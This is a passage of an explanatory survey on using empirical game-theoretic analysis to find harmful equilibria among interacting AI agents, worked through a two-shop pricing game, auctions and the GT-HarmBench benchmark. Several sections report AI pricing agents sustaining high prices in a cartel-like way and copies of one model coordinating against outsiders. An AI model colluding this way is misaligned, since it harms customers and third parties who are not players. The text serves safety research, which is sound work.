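# Empirical game-theoretic analysis for finding harmful equilibria among many AI agents

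## Games, strategies and equilibria

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying agents whose results depend on one another's choices. An analyst simulates the agents' interactions, uses the results to build a table of each agent's payoffs, and searches the table for equilibria, in which no agent would gain by changing its behaviour while the others kept theirs. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s, at first for bidding and pricing programs in markets too complicated to solve on paper. AI agents have begun to act for people and firms in shared settings such as financial markets, and a group of them could settle into joint behaviour that nobody wants even though each agent passed its own tests. The method may now have a use in AI safety, as a way to look for such behaviour before the agents are deployed.

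In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They sort the possible failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as rival sellers, may collude.

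Good results for each agent do not guarantee a good result for the group. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a small example in which a forbidden goal requires two capabilities and each of two agents has only one, so neither can reach the goal until they combine. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs a pair of agents that are safe on every input when each runs alone but unsafe when they run together. These proofs show that the problem can arise, but they don't measure how often it does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several experimental studies from 2026, including a comparison of single agents with multi-agent organisations, all using models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations met business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria. However, none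 of the reviewed studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so flaws in the agents themselves may have caused part of the problem.

Neither proof involves incentives. An adaptive agent will change its behavior when the other agents change theirs, so predicting where a group of such agents ends up requires game theory.

### A game with two prices

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. A player is any decision-maker whose choices affect the result. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do, and a payoff is a number that measures how well a player does by its own objective, such as profit. A strategy profile assigns one strategy to each player. These definitions follow *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025), the standard survey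 of the method.

Suppose two rival shops sell the same product and each leaves its pricing to an AI agent. Each agent chooses a Low or High price without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff, and the second is agent B's.

| | B prices Low | B prices High |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices Low** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **A prices High** | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both shops price Low, they share the customers and earn 2 each. If both price High, they still share the customers but earn 4 each because the margin is larger. When the prices differ, the cheaper shop takes all the customers and earns 3, while the other earns nothing. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, analyses a game with exactly these payoffs under its usual name, the stag hunt.

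The game is symmetric because both agents have the same strategies, and if they swap strategies, they swap payoffs. With more than two players, symmetry means a player's payoff depends on its own strategy and on how many others choose each strategy, not on which others do.

### Best responses and regret

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other agent prices Low, the best response is Low, which earns 2, while High earns 0. High is the best response to an agent that prices High, because it earns 4 and Low earns only 3.

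A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies, so no player gains by changing only its own. Low/Low is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switches to High alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. High/High is also one, because an agent that undercuts the other lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. High/High is better for both shops but not for their customers, who are not players and have no payoff in the table.

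Low/High is not an equilibrium, and its regret measures how far it is from being one. A player's regret is the most it could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. The regret of a profile is the largest regret of any player. At Low/High, the low-price agent could gain 1 by raising its price and the high-price agent could gain 2 by cutting its price, so the profile has regret 2. A Nash equilibrium has regret zero. A profile with regret of at most some small number ε is an approximate, or ε-Nash, equilibrium. Approximate equilibria are usually the best an analyst can hope for when payoffs are estimated from simulation.

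So far each agent has used a pure strategy, a single definite choice. It may also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and then its payoff is the average over the draws. Say that the other agent prices High with probability q. The two prices then earn

High: 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q

Low: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

These are equal when q = 2/3. If both agents price High with probability 2/3, each expects to earn the same from either price, so neither can gain by changing, and this is a third equilibrium. Each agent earns 8/3 on average, about 2.67, and the two shops charge different prices with probability 4/9.

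The mixed equilibrium is fragile. If both agents price High with probability 0.7 instead, High earns 2.8, Low earns 2.7 and the mixture earns 2.77. The regret is only 0.03, so the profile is a very good approximate equilibrium, but each agent's best response is now to always price High. Small regret means that no agent can gain much by switching strategy, though even a small gain is a reason to switch.

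Van Damme points out that in a mixed equilibrium, an indifferent player has no reason of its own to randomise in the required proportions; it does so only to keep the others in equilibrium. One answer, which he credits to the game theorist John Harsanyi, is to interpret the probabilities as what the other players expect. If each agent has slight private information about its own payoffs, it can follow a deterministic rule and still look random from outside.

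### Agents that share a signal

In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, but agents that watch the same signal can coordinate their actions. For example, a mediator could flip a coin and privately recommend High to both agents on heads and Low to both on tails. An agent that hears "High" can infer that the other heard it too, so it earns 4 by obeying and 3 by undercutting. An agent that hears "Low" earns 2 by obeying and 0 by deviating. Both therefore obey, and each earns 3 on average. No pair of independent mixed strategies makes the agents always match while playing each action half the time.

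The coin flip is a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint actions such that a player told its own action gains nothing by choosing another. In the two-price game, an agent told High gains 1 by obeying if the other was told High and loses 2 if the other was told Low, so both-High must be at least twice as likely as either mismatched outcome. By the same reasoning for an agent told Low, both-Low must be at least half as likely as either mismatched outcome. The mixed equilibrium meets both conditions with equality, since both-High has probability 4/9, both-Low has probability 1/9, and each mismatched outcome has probability 2/9.

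A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker notion than a correlated equilibrium. *Correlated optimin* (Seven, 2026) distinguishes the two by when a player may deviate. In a correlated equilibrium, the player decides whether to follow its recommendation after hearing it, whereas in a coarse one it must choose beforehand between following whatever recommendation it receives and committing to one fixed action.

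Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a correlated equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks at random among the six pairs of different moves and tells each player only their own move. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A player who always obeys averages zero. So does a player who commits in advance to any one move, because the opponent is equally likely to play each of the three. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who has been told "rock" knows that the opponent will play paper or scissors, with equal probability. Playing scissors beats paper and ties scissors, for an average of 1/2, while playing rock averages zero. The player gains by deviating, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

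The two tests are the same in the two-price game, because committing to Low in advance changes a player's action only when the recommendation is High. *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) shows that coarse correlated equilibrium never imposes more conditions than correlated equilibrium, and imposes equally many only when every player has exactly two actions.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the broader concepts can allow very different outcomes. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) describes games in which the total payoff of the best coarse correlated equilibrium exceeds that of the best correlated equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor. An analyst who looks only for Nash equilibria could therefore miss joint behaviour that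 agents reach through a common signal, such as a market feed they all read.

### Policies and how training produces them

Real pricing agents choose repeatedly and react to what they observe. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual set-up. At each step the agent has an internal state, which summarizes what it has observed so far. Its policy is the rule that turns this state into an action. The environment then returns a new observation, and the agent updates its state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. Often a discount factor shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 15 steps away is multiplied by 0.86.

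In a game, an agent's policy is its strategy, and the number of possible policies grows quickly with the agent's memory. If two agents each choose between two prices every day, an agent that remembers only yesterday's prices faces four possible situations, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 deterministic rules for setting today's price. With two days of memory, it faces 16 situations and has 65,536 rules. Instead of listing every rule, researchers often represent the policy as a neural network with adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning methods let the agent act and collect rewards, then adjust the parameters so that choices that led to higher total rewards become more likely.

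For a learning agent, the other agents are part of the environment. If their strategies stay fixed, training amounts to a search for a best response. In the two-price game, if training works, an agent will learn to price Low against a rival that prices High 60% of the time, because 60% is below the threshold of 2/3. Against a rival that prices High 70% of the time, it will learn to price High. When both agents learn at once, each agent's best response can change as the other learns, and the strategies they end up with can depend on the ones they started with.

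### Why there are several equilibria, and which one occurs

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His proof maps each profile to the set of profiles that are best responses to it, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some profile belongs to its own set. Nash's result does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique. He noted that in two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but that this need not hold in other games. The equilibria of the two-price game, for example, have expected payoffs of 2, 8/3 and 4.

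This game has several equilibria because each agent does best by matching the other. The definition of equilibrium considers only one agent deviating at a time, so two agents can remain at Low/Low even though both would gain by moving to High together. An agent that moves alone loses everything it was earning. Van Damme reports that almost every game has an odd number of equilibria, and that a game with k pure equilibria normally has at least k − 1 mixed ones. This is consistent with the two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium found above.

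There are reasons to expect either High/High or Low/Low. High/High is payoff-dominant, meaning that it pays both agents more than either alternative. Low/Low is risk-dominant, meaning that it is safer. Low is the better price unless the other agent prices High with probability above 2/3, so an agent with no idea what to expect has more reason to choose it. In a two-player, two-strategy game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone, which is 2 × 2 = 4 at Low/Low and 1 × 1 = 1 at High/High.

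In their 1988 general theory of how to select one equilibrium in every game, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. Van Damme finds their arguments for this unconvincing. Robert Aumann objected to the idea that the agents could settle the matter by talking. An agent that intends to price Low still prefers the other to price High, because it then earns 3 instead of 2. It would therefore promise High whatever it meant to do, so the promise carries no information.

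Van Damme's work with Hans Carlsson favours the safe equilibrium. Applied to this game, their approach replaces the payoff of 2 at Low/Low with an unknown number x, and the payoff of 3 for undercutting with x + 1. Each agent observes x with a slight error. If x is above 3, Low is best whatever the other agent does; if x is below 0, High is. An agent that sees a value just under 3 must allow for the other having seen a value just over 3 and chosen Low, which makes Low the better choice there too. Repeating this reasoning extends the range where Low is best downwards from 3, and similar reasoning extends the range where High is best upwards from 0, until the two ranges meet at x = 3/2. Above that value both agents price Low. The original game has x = 2, so a little uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to rule out the equilibrium that both agents prefer. Models of learning and evolution with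 occasional random experiments can also favour the safe equilibrium, because it is risk-dominant and so can be reached from a wider range of starting points.

With more than two players, even measures of risk can disagree about which equilibrium to select. Suppose that three agents each earn 1 from High if all three choose it and 0 from High otherwise, while Low always earns 0.35. Harsanyi and Selten's measure selects High for everyone, since (1 − 0.35)² is about 0.42 and exceeds 0.35. Carlsson and van Damme's selects Low, since 0.35 exceeds 1/3. An analyst who computes one equilibrium of such a game has found a possible outcome, but has no agreed theory for ruling out the other equilibria.

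## What makes an equilibrium harmful

A profile is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing its strategy alone. This condition concerns only incentives, so an analyst has to measure harm separately. A profile counts as a harmful equilibrium if its regret is zero, or at most a small tolerance ε, and its score on a stated measure of harm exceeds a stated limit. The measure may cover the players, outsiders or both.

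In the two-price game, the outsiders are the customers. Suppose their harm is 0 when both shops price Low and 6 when both price High. When the prices differ, everyone buys from the cheaper shop, but some customers have to travel further, so the harm is 2. The limit in this example is 1.

| Outcome | Regret | Shops' total payoff | Customer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low/Low | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| One Low, one High | 2 | 3 | 2 |
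| Mixed equilibrium (average) | 0 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| High/High | 0 | 8 | 6 |

Low/Low is an equilibrium but does no harm. When the agents set different prices, the harm exceeds the limit, but either agent would gain by switching its price, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. The harmful equilibria are High/High and the mixed equilibrium, which both exceed the harm limit.

An equilibrium can have a low average harm and still include a bad outcome. In the correlated equilibrium where a coin flip sends both agents to High or both to Low, customers suffer a harm of 3 on average but a harm of 6 half the time. If the limit were 4, the analyst would have to say whether it applied to the average or to each day.

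The incentives in a game also don't show which equilibrium is the good one. Suppose each agent receives a bonus of 5 whenever the other prices Low. An agent cannot affect its own bonus, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same. But the shops now earn 14 in total at Low/Low, while they still earn 8 at High/High.

### The price of anarchy

The best-known measure of how bad an equilibrium can be is the price of anarchy. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) defined it as the ratio of the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium to the cost of the social optimum. For payoffs, it is the best total payoff divided by the total payoff of the worst equilibrium, which is 8/4 = 2 in the two-price game.

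Low/Low is the bad outcome by this measure, even though it is the only one that does customers no harm, because the ratio counts only the players' payoffs. If we subtract customer harm from the shops' total, Low/Low scores 4, High/High scores 2 and the mixed equilibrium scores 1.78. Low/Low is then the best outcome, the mixed equilibrium is the worst of the three equilibria, and the ratio is 2.25. The analyst therefore has to decide whose welfare to count, and how much, before starting the search.

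Different harms can be measured separately rather than as a single total. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained small language models on a reward equal to the agent's payoff minus three penalties. The first is for exploitability, meaning how much hostile opponents gain at the agent's expense. The second is for collusion, which they estimate by pairing the agent with a partner willing to collude. The third is for harm to the wider system, which they define according to the setting, for example as depletion in a resource game or the rate of failed talks in a negotiation. They tuned the penalty weights separately for each game, so the weights do not provide a universal scale of harm.

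*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) criticises the price of anarchy because the ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the two-price game changes no incentives, but it raises the price of anarchy from 2 to 6/2 = 3. Subtracting 1.9 raises it to 21, and adding 10 lowers it to about 1.17.

The main results of Piliouras and colleagues concern congestion games, in which agents share resources such as roads and each resource costs more as more agents use it. A classic theorem limits the price of anarchy to at most 5/2 when the cost is a straight-line function of the number of users, with no negative coefficients. The theorem does not cover a machine that takes 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one because it has to cool down in between. Its time for x tasks is 2x −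 1, which is positive for one or more tasks but includes a negative constant. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit once such costs are allowed, even with only two agents and two strategies each.

They also argue that the worst equilibria are often ones that learning agents would never stay in. The textbook examples make the ratio as large as possible by setting the costs so that each agent is exactly indifferent between its strategy in the bad equilibrium and a better one. We can do the same to the two-price game by letting an agent that prices High against Low earn 2 instead of 0. Low/Low is still a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone still earns 2, and the ratio is still 2. But if one agent experiments by pricing High with any probability q > 0, the other earns 2 + 2q from High and only 2 + q from Low, so it has a reason to leave the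 equilibrium.

The point about scale seems to me to rule out using the ratio as a safety threshold, unless zero has a real meaning, as it does for hours of delay. A limit in natural units, such as how many dollars customers overpay, avoids this problem because moving the zero point moves the limit by the same amount. The point about stability is narrower. Piliouras and colleagues prove it for the standard worst-case constructions and for typical mixed equilibria in games where one function tracks every agent's incentives, and they accept that an equilibrium in which each agent strictly prefers its own strategy does attract learners. In the original two-price game, Low/Low and High/High are both of that kind. The mixed equilibrium is not, so learning agents would probably leave it, even though it is harmful on paper.

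### Six hard cases

High/High is an equilibrium of a single round only because undercutting pays 3. If it paid 5, Low would be the best price whatever the other agent did. Agents that meet every day could still keep prices high, as a cartel does, by following the rule "price High until the other prices Low, then price Low forever". With a discount factor of δ, obeying this rule is worth 4/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 5 today and 2 on every later day, or 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Obeying is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more. An equilibrium search can therefore find the cartel if its list of strategies includes rules that react to past prices. If the list contains only High and Low, the search will find only Low/Low.

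The information agents receive also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents that saw their rivals' raw price histories and named a single price could easily maintain high prices. Agents that worked from summaries and produced a distribution over prices moved towards the one-round equilibrium when they played copies of themselves.

An equilibrium can be harmful because it depletes a shared resource. In one example, ten agents manage fishing fleets, and each earns 10 if all of them hold back. An agent that fishes heavily earns an extra 3 but reduces everyone's earnings by 1, including its own. It gains 2 whatever the others do, so all ten fish heavily and each earns 10 + 3 − 10 = 3. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that competent agents acting rationally for their users can produce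 poor collective results like this one. A search will find this equilibrium easily because it is the only one, but it may miss the harm. If each simulated run ends before the fish run out, the payoffs will look fine, which is a reason to record the remaining stock as well.

Some harmful equilibria are inferior conventions. Suppose every agent uses an insecure message format, and any agent that switched alone could no longer talk to the others. They would all be better off if they all used a safer format, but using the insecure one is still an equilibrium. A search can in principle find the harmful equilibrium, provided it does not stop at the first equilibrium it finds, which may be the one with the safer format.

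Conventions can also hurt outsiders. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models social media accounts run by language models, which choose how much weight to give the opinions of each group of people. An account gains from appealing to large groups and loses from contradicting itself or resembling other accounts. In some equilibria of this game, every account ignores some groups entirely.

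A simpler model shows why. It omits the penalty for self-contradiction and has two accounts that each choose to serve either a group with 80% of the population or one with 20%. If both accounts serve the majority, each earns 0.8 minus a penalty for overlap. An account that switched to the minority would earn 0.2, so ignoring the minority is an equilibrium as long as the overlap penalty is at most 0.6. In the full model, the platform's ranking rules effectively set this penalty, so the platform could remove the equilibrium by rewarding variety more.

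**Endless cycling.** Drivers choose each day between two identical roads, and the delay on a road is the share of drivers on it raised to the power p. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the best possible outcome. But Piliouras and colleagues prove that if drivers learn by shifting strongly enough towards whichever road was faster, the split never settles. Most drivers crowd onto one road one day and onto the other the next. In the limit of very strong reactions, everyone is on the same road and faces a delay of 1, compared with (1/2)^p under an even split. That is 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times when p is 4.

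An equilibrium search misses the harm here entirely, because it correctly reports a single equilibrium that is harmless. Averages also hide the harm, since each road carries half of the traffic over two days. To find it, an analyst has to simulate the learning and add up the harm from each day.

Agents may eventually reach a good equilibrium but do a lot of damage during the transient, the period before they get there. In one four-player congestion game that Piliouras and colleagues simulated, learning paths that pass near a bad equilibrium become very slow before they move on to the best one. A search for equilibria would find the bad one, but an analyst who dismissed it as unstable would overlook the long delay. Other transients pass near no equilibrium, so the search cannot find them.

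Many copies of one model may make the same mistake for no strategic reason. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of copies on games in which both must choose the same option without talking. Their success rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the order of the options was shuffled at random, so some of the matching had come from a habit of choosing whatever was listed first. That habit helps when copies need to match, but it would send them all to the first server if they needed to spread out over two. Any one copy could then gain a lot by switching, so its regret is large and the outcome is not an equilibrium. A search that assumes best responses will therefore rule it out, but running the actual agents together and measuring the harm would reveal it.

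The analysis can also produce false alarms. Piliouras and colleagues construct learning rules that converge quickly to a coarse correlated equilibrium even though every agent, in every period, plays a strategy that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. They designed the rules to produce this result, so it doesn't predict how ordinary agents behave. Still, it means that a harmful coarse correlated equilibrium needs further checking before anyone treats it as a likely outcome.

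### Agents that move together

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but agents may still gain by changing together, as both would at Low/Low. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, called strong equilibrium, which requires that no group of agents of any size can change strategies together so that every member gains. Low/Low fails this test, while High/High passes because no outcome gives either agent a payoff above 4.

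The strong test may be too strict, because members of the deviating group might not stick to their new plan. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. Under their definition, a joint deviation counts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within the deviating group would want to make a further deviation that is also self-enforcing. A profile is coalition-proof if no group would want to make a self-enforcing deviation from it.

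The distinction between strong and coalition-proof equilibria does not matter in the two-price game. The move to High/High is self-enforcing because undercutting lowers an agent's payoff from 4 to 3, so Low/Low is not coalition-proof either. The distinction does matter if undercutting yields 5. Both agents would still prefer High/High to Low/Low, but each would break an agreement to play it, so Low/Low is coalition-proof even though it is not strong. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, make the same point with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard name for a game with these incentives.

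These tests make the stability condition stricter, but they don't measure harm. In this example, the equilibrium that survives every joint deviation is the one that hurts customers most, so an analyst who relied on the tests to rule out "bad" equilibria would protect the shops at the customers' expense.

Moreno and Wooders extend the idea of coalition-proof equilibrium to agents that can coordinate through a shared signal. In one of their games, three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, the first two win a penny each and the third loses two. Otherwise the third wins two and the others lose one each. When everyone randomises independently, the first two players lose half a penny on average and the third gains one. If the first two secretly agree to show the same face, chosen at random, all three average zero. This correlated plan is coalition-proof, while no ordinary Nash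 equilibrium of the game is. Two agents with a private channel can therefore remove a third agent's advantage, and a search limited to independent strategies would miss this. Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium even when correlated plans are allowed, so a search may find none.

The correlated version of coalition-proofness seems the best fit for agents that can talk but cannot make binding commitments, though it assumes they can agree on a joint plan. Aumann's objection from the previous section still applies, because in the two-price game an agent would promise High whatever it intended to do.

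When agents share weights, the number of players is no longer obvious. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman et al., 2026) treats the companies that provide the models as the players. Each provider instructs its clients and wants their combined payoff to be high. In a one-off game, new equilibria can appear only if some provider advises clients in more than one role, such as both buyers and sellers. Otherwise, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as if each client played for itself.

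In their Prisoner's Dilemma example, two clients who cooperate get −2 each, and two who defect get −4 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role, and another advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another, and the small provider tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3, while the small provider's clients average −0.4.

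If one provider sets both shops' prices to maximise their combined payoff, it will choose High/High for a total of 8, even in the version where undercutting pays 5. The shops need no agreement or threat, because there is no rival left to deviate. Shaki and colleagues prove that, with repeated play, competing providers can sustain as an approximate equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by itself.

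The paper describes its model as forward-looking. Developers today mostly optimise a model to help each user rather than to raise the combined payoff of all users, so copies with the same weights may behave alike without pursuing a common aim. A cautious analyst could run the search twice, once with each agent as a player and once with each provider as a player, and compare the harmful equilibria found.

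### GT-HarmBench

GT-HarmBench, a benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, tests how language models choose in high-stakes games. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these as involving strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each with one or more of six standard games, all symmetric, with two players who each have two actions. This gave 1,816 risk-game pairs. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story and a payoff table for each pair, and graded the results for realism and fidelity to the game. The benchmark consists of the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

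One model did the sorting, writing and grading, so its errors could affect the whole set. The checks on this are fairly reassuring. A program confirmed that 1,530 of the payoff tables had the right structure, and two members of the research team labelled 30 stories by game without seeing the payoffs and agreed on 26.

In the main test, each of 15 models played against itself. It read the story from each player's side, without a payoff table, and recommended an action for that player. The result counted as socially optimal if the two actions gave the highest total payoff. The models achieved this in 61% of cases on average, ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are for a past generation of models.

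The averages were 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 57% in the stag hunt (the type of game that the two shops play) and 77% in Chicken, where the worst outcome comes when both players are aggressive. The remaining 39% of cases therefore include both harmful equilibria and mistakes. Two copies that both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma are in a harmful equilibrium. If they fail to match in a coordination game, they have made a mistake that an equilibrium search would not predict, because each would gain by switching.

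The way the games were presented changed how the models played. When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs to the stories, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points and socially optimal play fell by 10.6. When they showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemma games. A payoff table may therefore predict an agent's behaviour well when the agent sees the table, but less well when it sees a realistic situation.

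They also tried to improve the outcomes by adding text to the prompt in several ways. A mediator that privately recommends actions to both players, much like the coin flip in the two-price game, raised the share of optimal outcomes by 31 points on average across six models. Communication was less reliable. In Chicken, exchanging messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%, because models that expected the other side to give way often went straight ahead.

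The scoring rule adds up only the two players' payoffs and, like the price of anarchy, ignores effects on anyone else. In the two-price game, it would therefore give High/High the top score. The stories are about elections, wars and medical care, where most of the people affected are not players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma about two AI companies that could both restrict political manipulation, the companies' joint interest happens to agree with the voters', but the method does not guarantee this.

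Fixed games with two players and two actions also leave out unequal roles, private information, sequential moves, repeated play and groups of more than two, as Cobben and colleagues note. They add that their models advise a decision-maker instead of acting themselves. Several of the hard cases above depend on the missing features. A cartel that punishes undercutting needs repeated play, and a coalition against a third party needs at least three players. The agents also cannot invent an action that is not on the list. Above all, a benchmark's designers set the payoffs in advance, whereas nobody knows the payoffs before a real deployment.

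## Estimating a game from simulations

Before agents are deployed, their payoffs are unknown, but an analyst can often build a simulator of the setting, run the agents in it and record each agent's payoff. Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses these records to build a model, called the empirical game, in six steps.

1. Choose a short list of candidate strategies for each player, such as hand-written rules, one rule with different settings, or trained policies.
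2. Simulate each profile of listed strategies many times, because chance affects every run.
3. Average each player's payoffs over the runs and enter the averages in a table.
4. Solve the restricted game, in which players may use only the listed strategies.
5. Test deviations. If the table lacks a profile in which one player departs from a candidate equilibrium, simulate that profile. The candidate fails if the departure pays.
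6. Run more simulations where the answer is still in doubt, and return to step 3.

An analyst can confirm a pure equilibrium without filling the whole payoff table, using only the payoffs of that profile and of the profiles one deviation away. Wellman and colleagues describe a search method that typically finds and confirms a low-regret profile after simulating a small fraction of the possible profiles. But a search that stops after confirming one equilibrium may never simulate the part of the table that contains a harmful one.

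William Walsh estimated a game in this way in his 2001 doctoral dissertation on agents bidding for places in a supply chain. In 2002 he and colleagues at IBM studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and argued for equilibrium analysis of simulated games in general. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan then developed the method systematically, and Wellman set it out under its present name in 2006. One of the group's early studies helped explain why trading agents in a 2003 supply-chain tournament had collectively fallen into bouts of ruinous price cutting.

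### A payoff table for three bidders

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with a seller who auctions three goods, one after another, to three bidders. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Before each auction, a bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The candidate strategies are to bid 30%, 50% or 70% of it. A lower bid wins less often but leaves more profit when it wins.

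Three bidders with three strategies each can form 27 profiles. The game is symmetric, so only the number of bidders using each strategy matters, which leaves ten distinct profiles. Walsh and his colleagues called a table like the one below a heuristic payoff table. Its payoffs are averages over 10,000 simulations of each profile, and the last column gives the regret calculated from them.

| Bidders at 30%, 50%, 70% | Payoff at 30% | Payoff at 50% | Payoff at 70% | Regret |
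|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 51.5 | – | – | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – | 7.3 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – | 3.8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 | 17.7 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 | 14.2 |
| 0, 3, 0 | – | 36.8 | – | 0.1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 | 11.3 |
| 0, 1, 2 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 | 9.4 |
| 0, 0, 3 | – | – | 22.0 | 7.9 |

In the second row, the 50% bidder earns 44.2. If it cut its bids to 30%, the profile would match the first row and it would earn 51.5, a gain of 7.3. The two 30% bidders cannot gain by switching, so the profile's regret is 7.3. Only the first row has zero regret, so "everyone bids 30%" is the only pure equilibrium of the empirical game.

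However, "everyone bids 50%" has a regret of only 0.1. A bidder earns 36.8 and would earn 36.9 by switching to 30%, but this difference could be sampling error. The true game may therefore have a second pure equilibrium.

The difference matters to the seller, who is not a player. When all three bid the same fraction, the bidder who values each good most wins it, so the total value of the goods to their winners is about 221 whatever the fraction is. The seller collects about 66 of this if everyone bids 30% and about 110 if everyone bids 50%. As with High/High in the two-price game, the equilibrium with the highest payoffs for the players is the worst one for the outsider.

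The equilibrium also depends on the number of bidders. With five bidders, each earns 37.6 if all bid 30%, but one who switches to 50% earns 39.2, so everyone bidding 30% is no longer an equilibrium. The payoff table for five bidders has 21 rows, and larger groups need far more.

### Populations that drift

Checking regret row by row works for pure profiles, but even a game with two strategies has infinitely many mixed ones. Analysts often search among these with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. Imagine a large population of agents, each with one pure strategy, who meet at random and play. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer:

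rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (its payoff − average payoff)

A program starts from some mixture and applies this rule in small steps until the shares stop changing, then checks the regret of the final mixture.

In the two-price game, let x be the share of agents that price High. High earns 4x and Low earns 2 + x, so the rule becomes

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(3x − 2)

The first two factors are never negative, so the direction depends on the sign of 3x − 2. A population that starts with more than 2/3 High drifts to High/High, and one that starts with less drifts to Low/Low. At exactly 2/3 it stays at the mixed equilibrium, but any small disturbance moves it away.

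The starting points that lead to an equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Here the basin of High/High covers a third of the range and that of Low/Low covers two thirds. A single search from an even mixture will end at Low/Low and miss the harmful equilibrium, High/High. With ten random starting points, the chance of missing it falls to (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. Random starts will almost never find the mixed equilibrium, so the analyst needs another algorithm to find it. Wellman and colleagues recommend having a backup algorithm in any case.

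The size of the basin implies a one-in-three chance of High/High only if the population starts at a random point and learns exactly as the rule describes. Agents that had learned from records of a market with high prices might all start above 2/3, and would then reach High/High every time.

The size of the High/High basin also depends on how the analyst models the population. If each shop has its own population, which adapts to the other shop's, a starting point is a pair of shares, one for each population. The basin then covers about 26% of the possible pairs instead of 33%.

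Basins of attraction better show how resilient an equilibrium is. Once the whole population prices High, more than a third would have to switch to Low before the rest had a reason to follow.

Under replicator dynamics, the shares of the population playing each strategy sometimes never settle. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives an example in which each strategy divides 100 units among five contests, and the player with more units in a contest wins it. An even split of 20 each loses three of the five contests to the division 1, 32, 33, 1, 33. That division loses three to 10, 10, 35, 35, 10, which loses three to the even split. The shares circle around the mixed equilibrium of these three strategies, so a program that runs until they settle would not find it.

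### Ranking profiles by time spent

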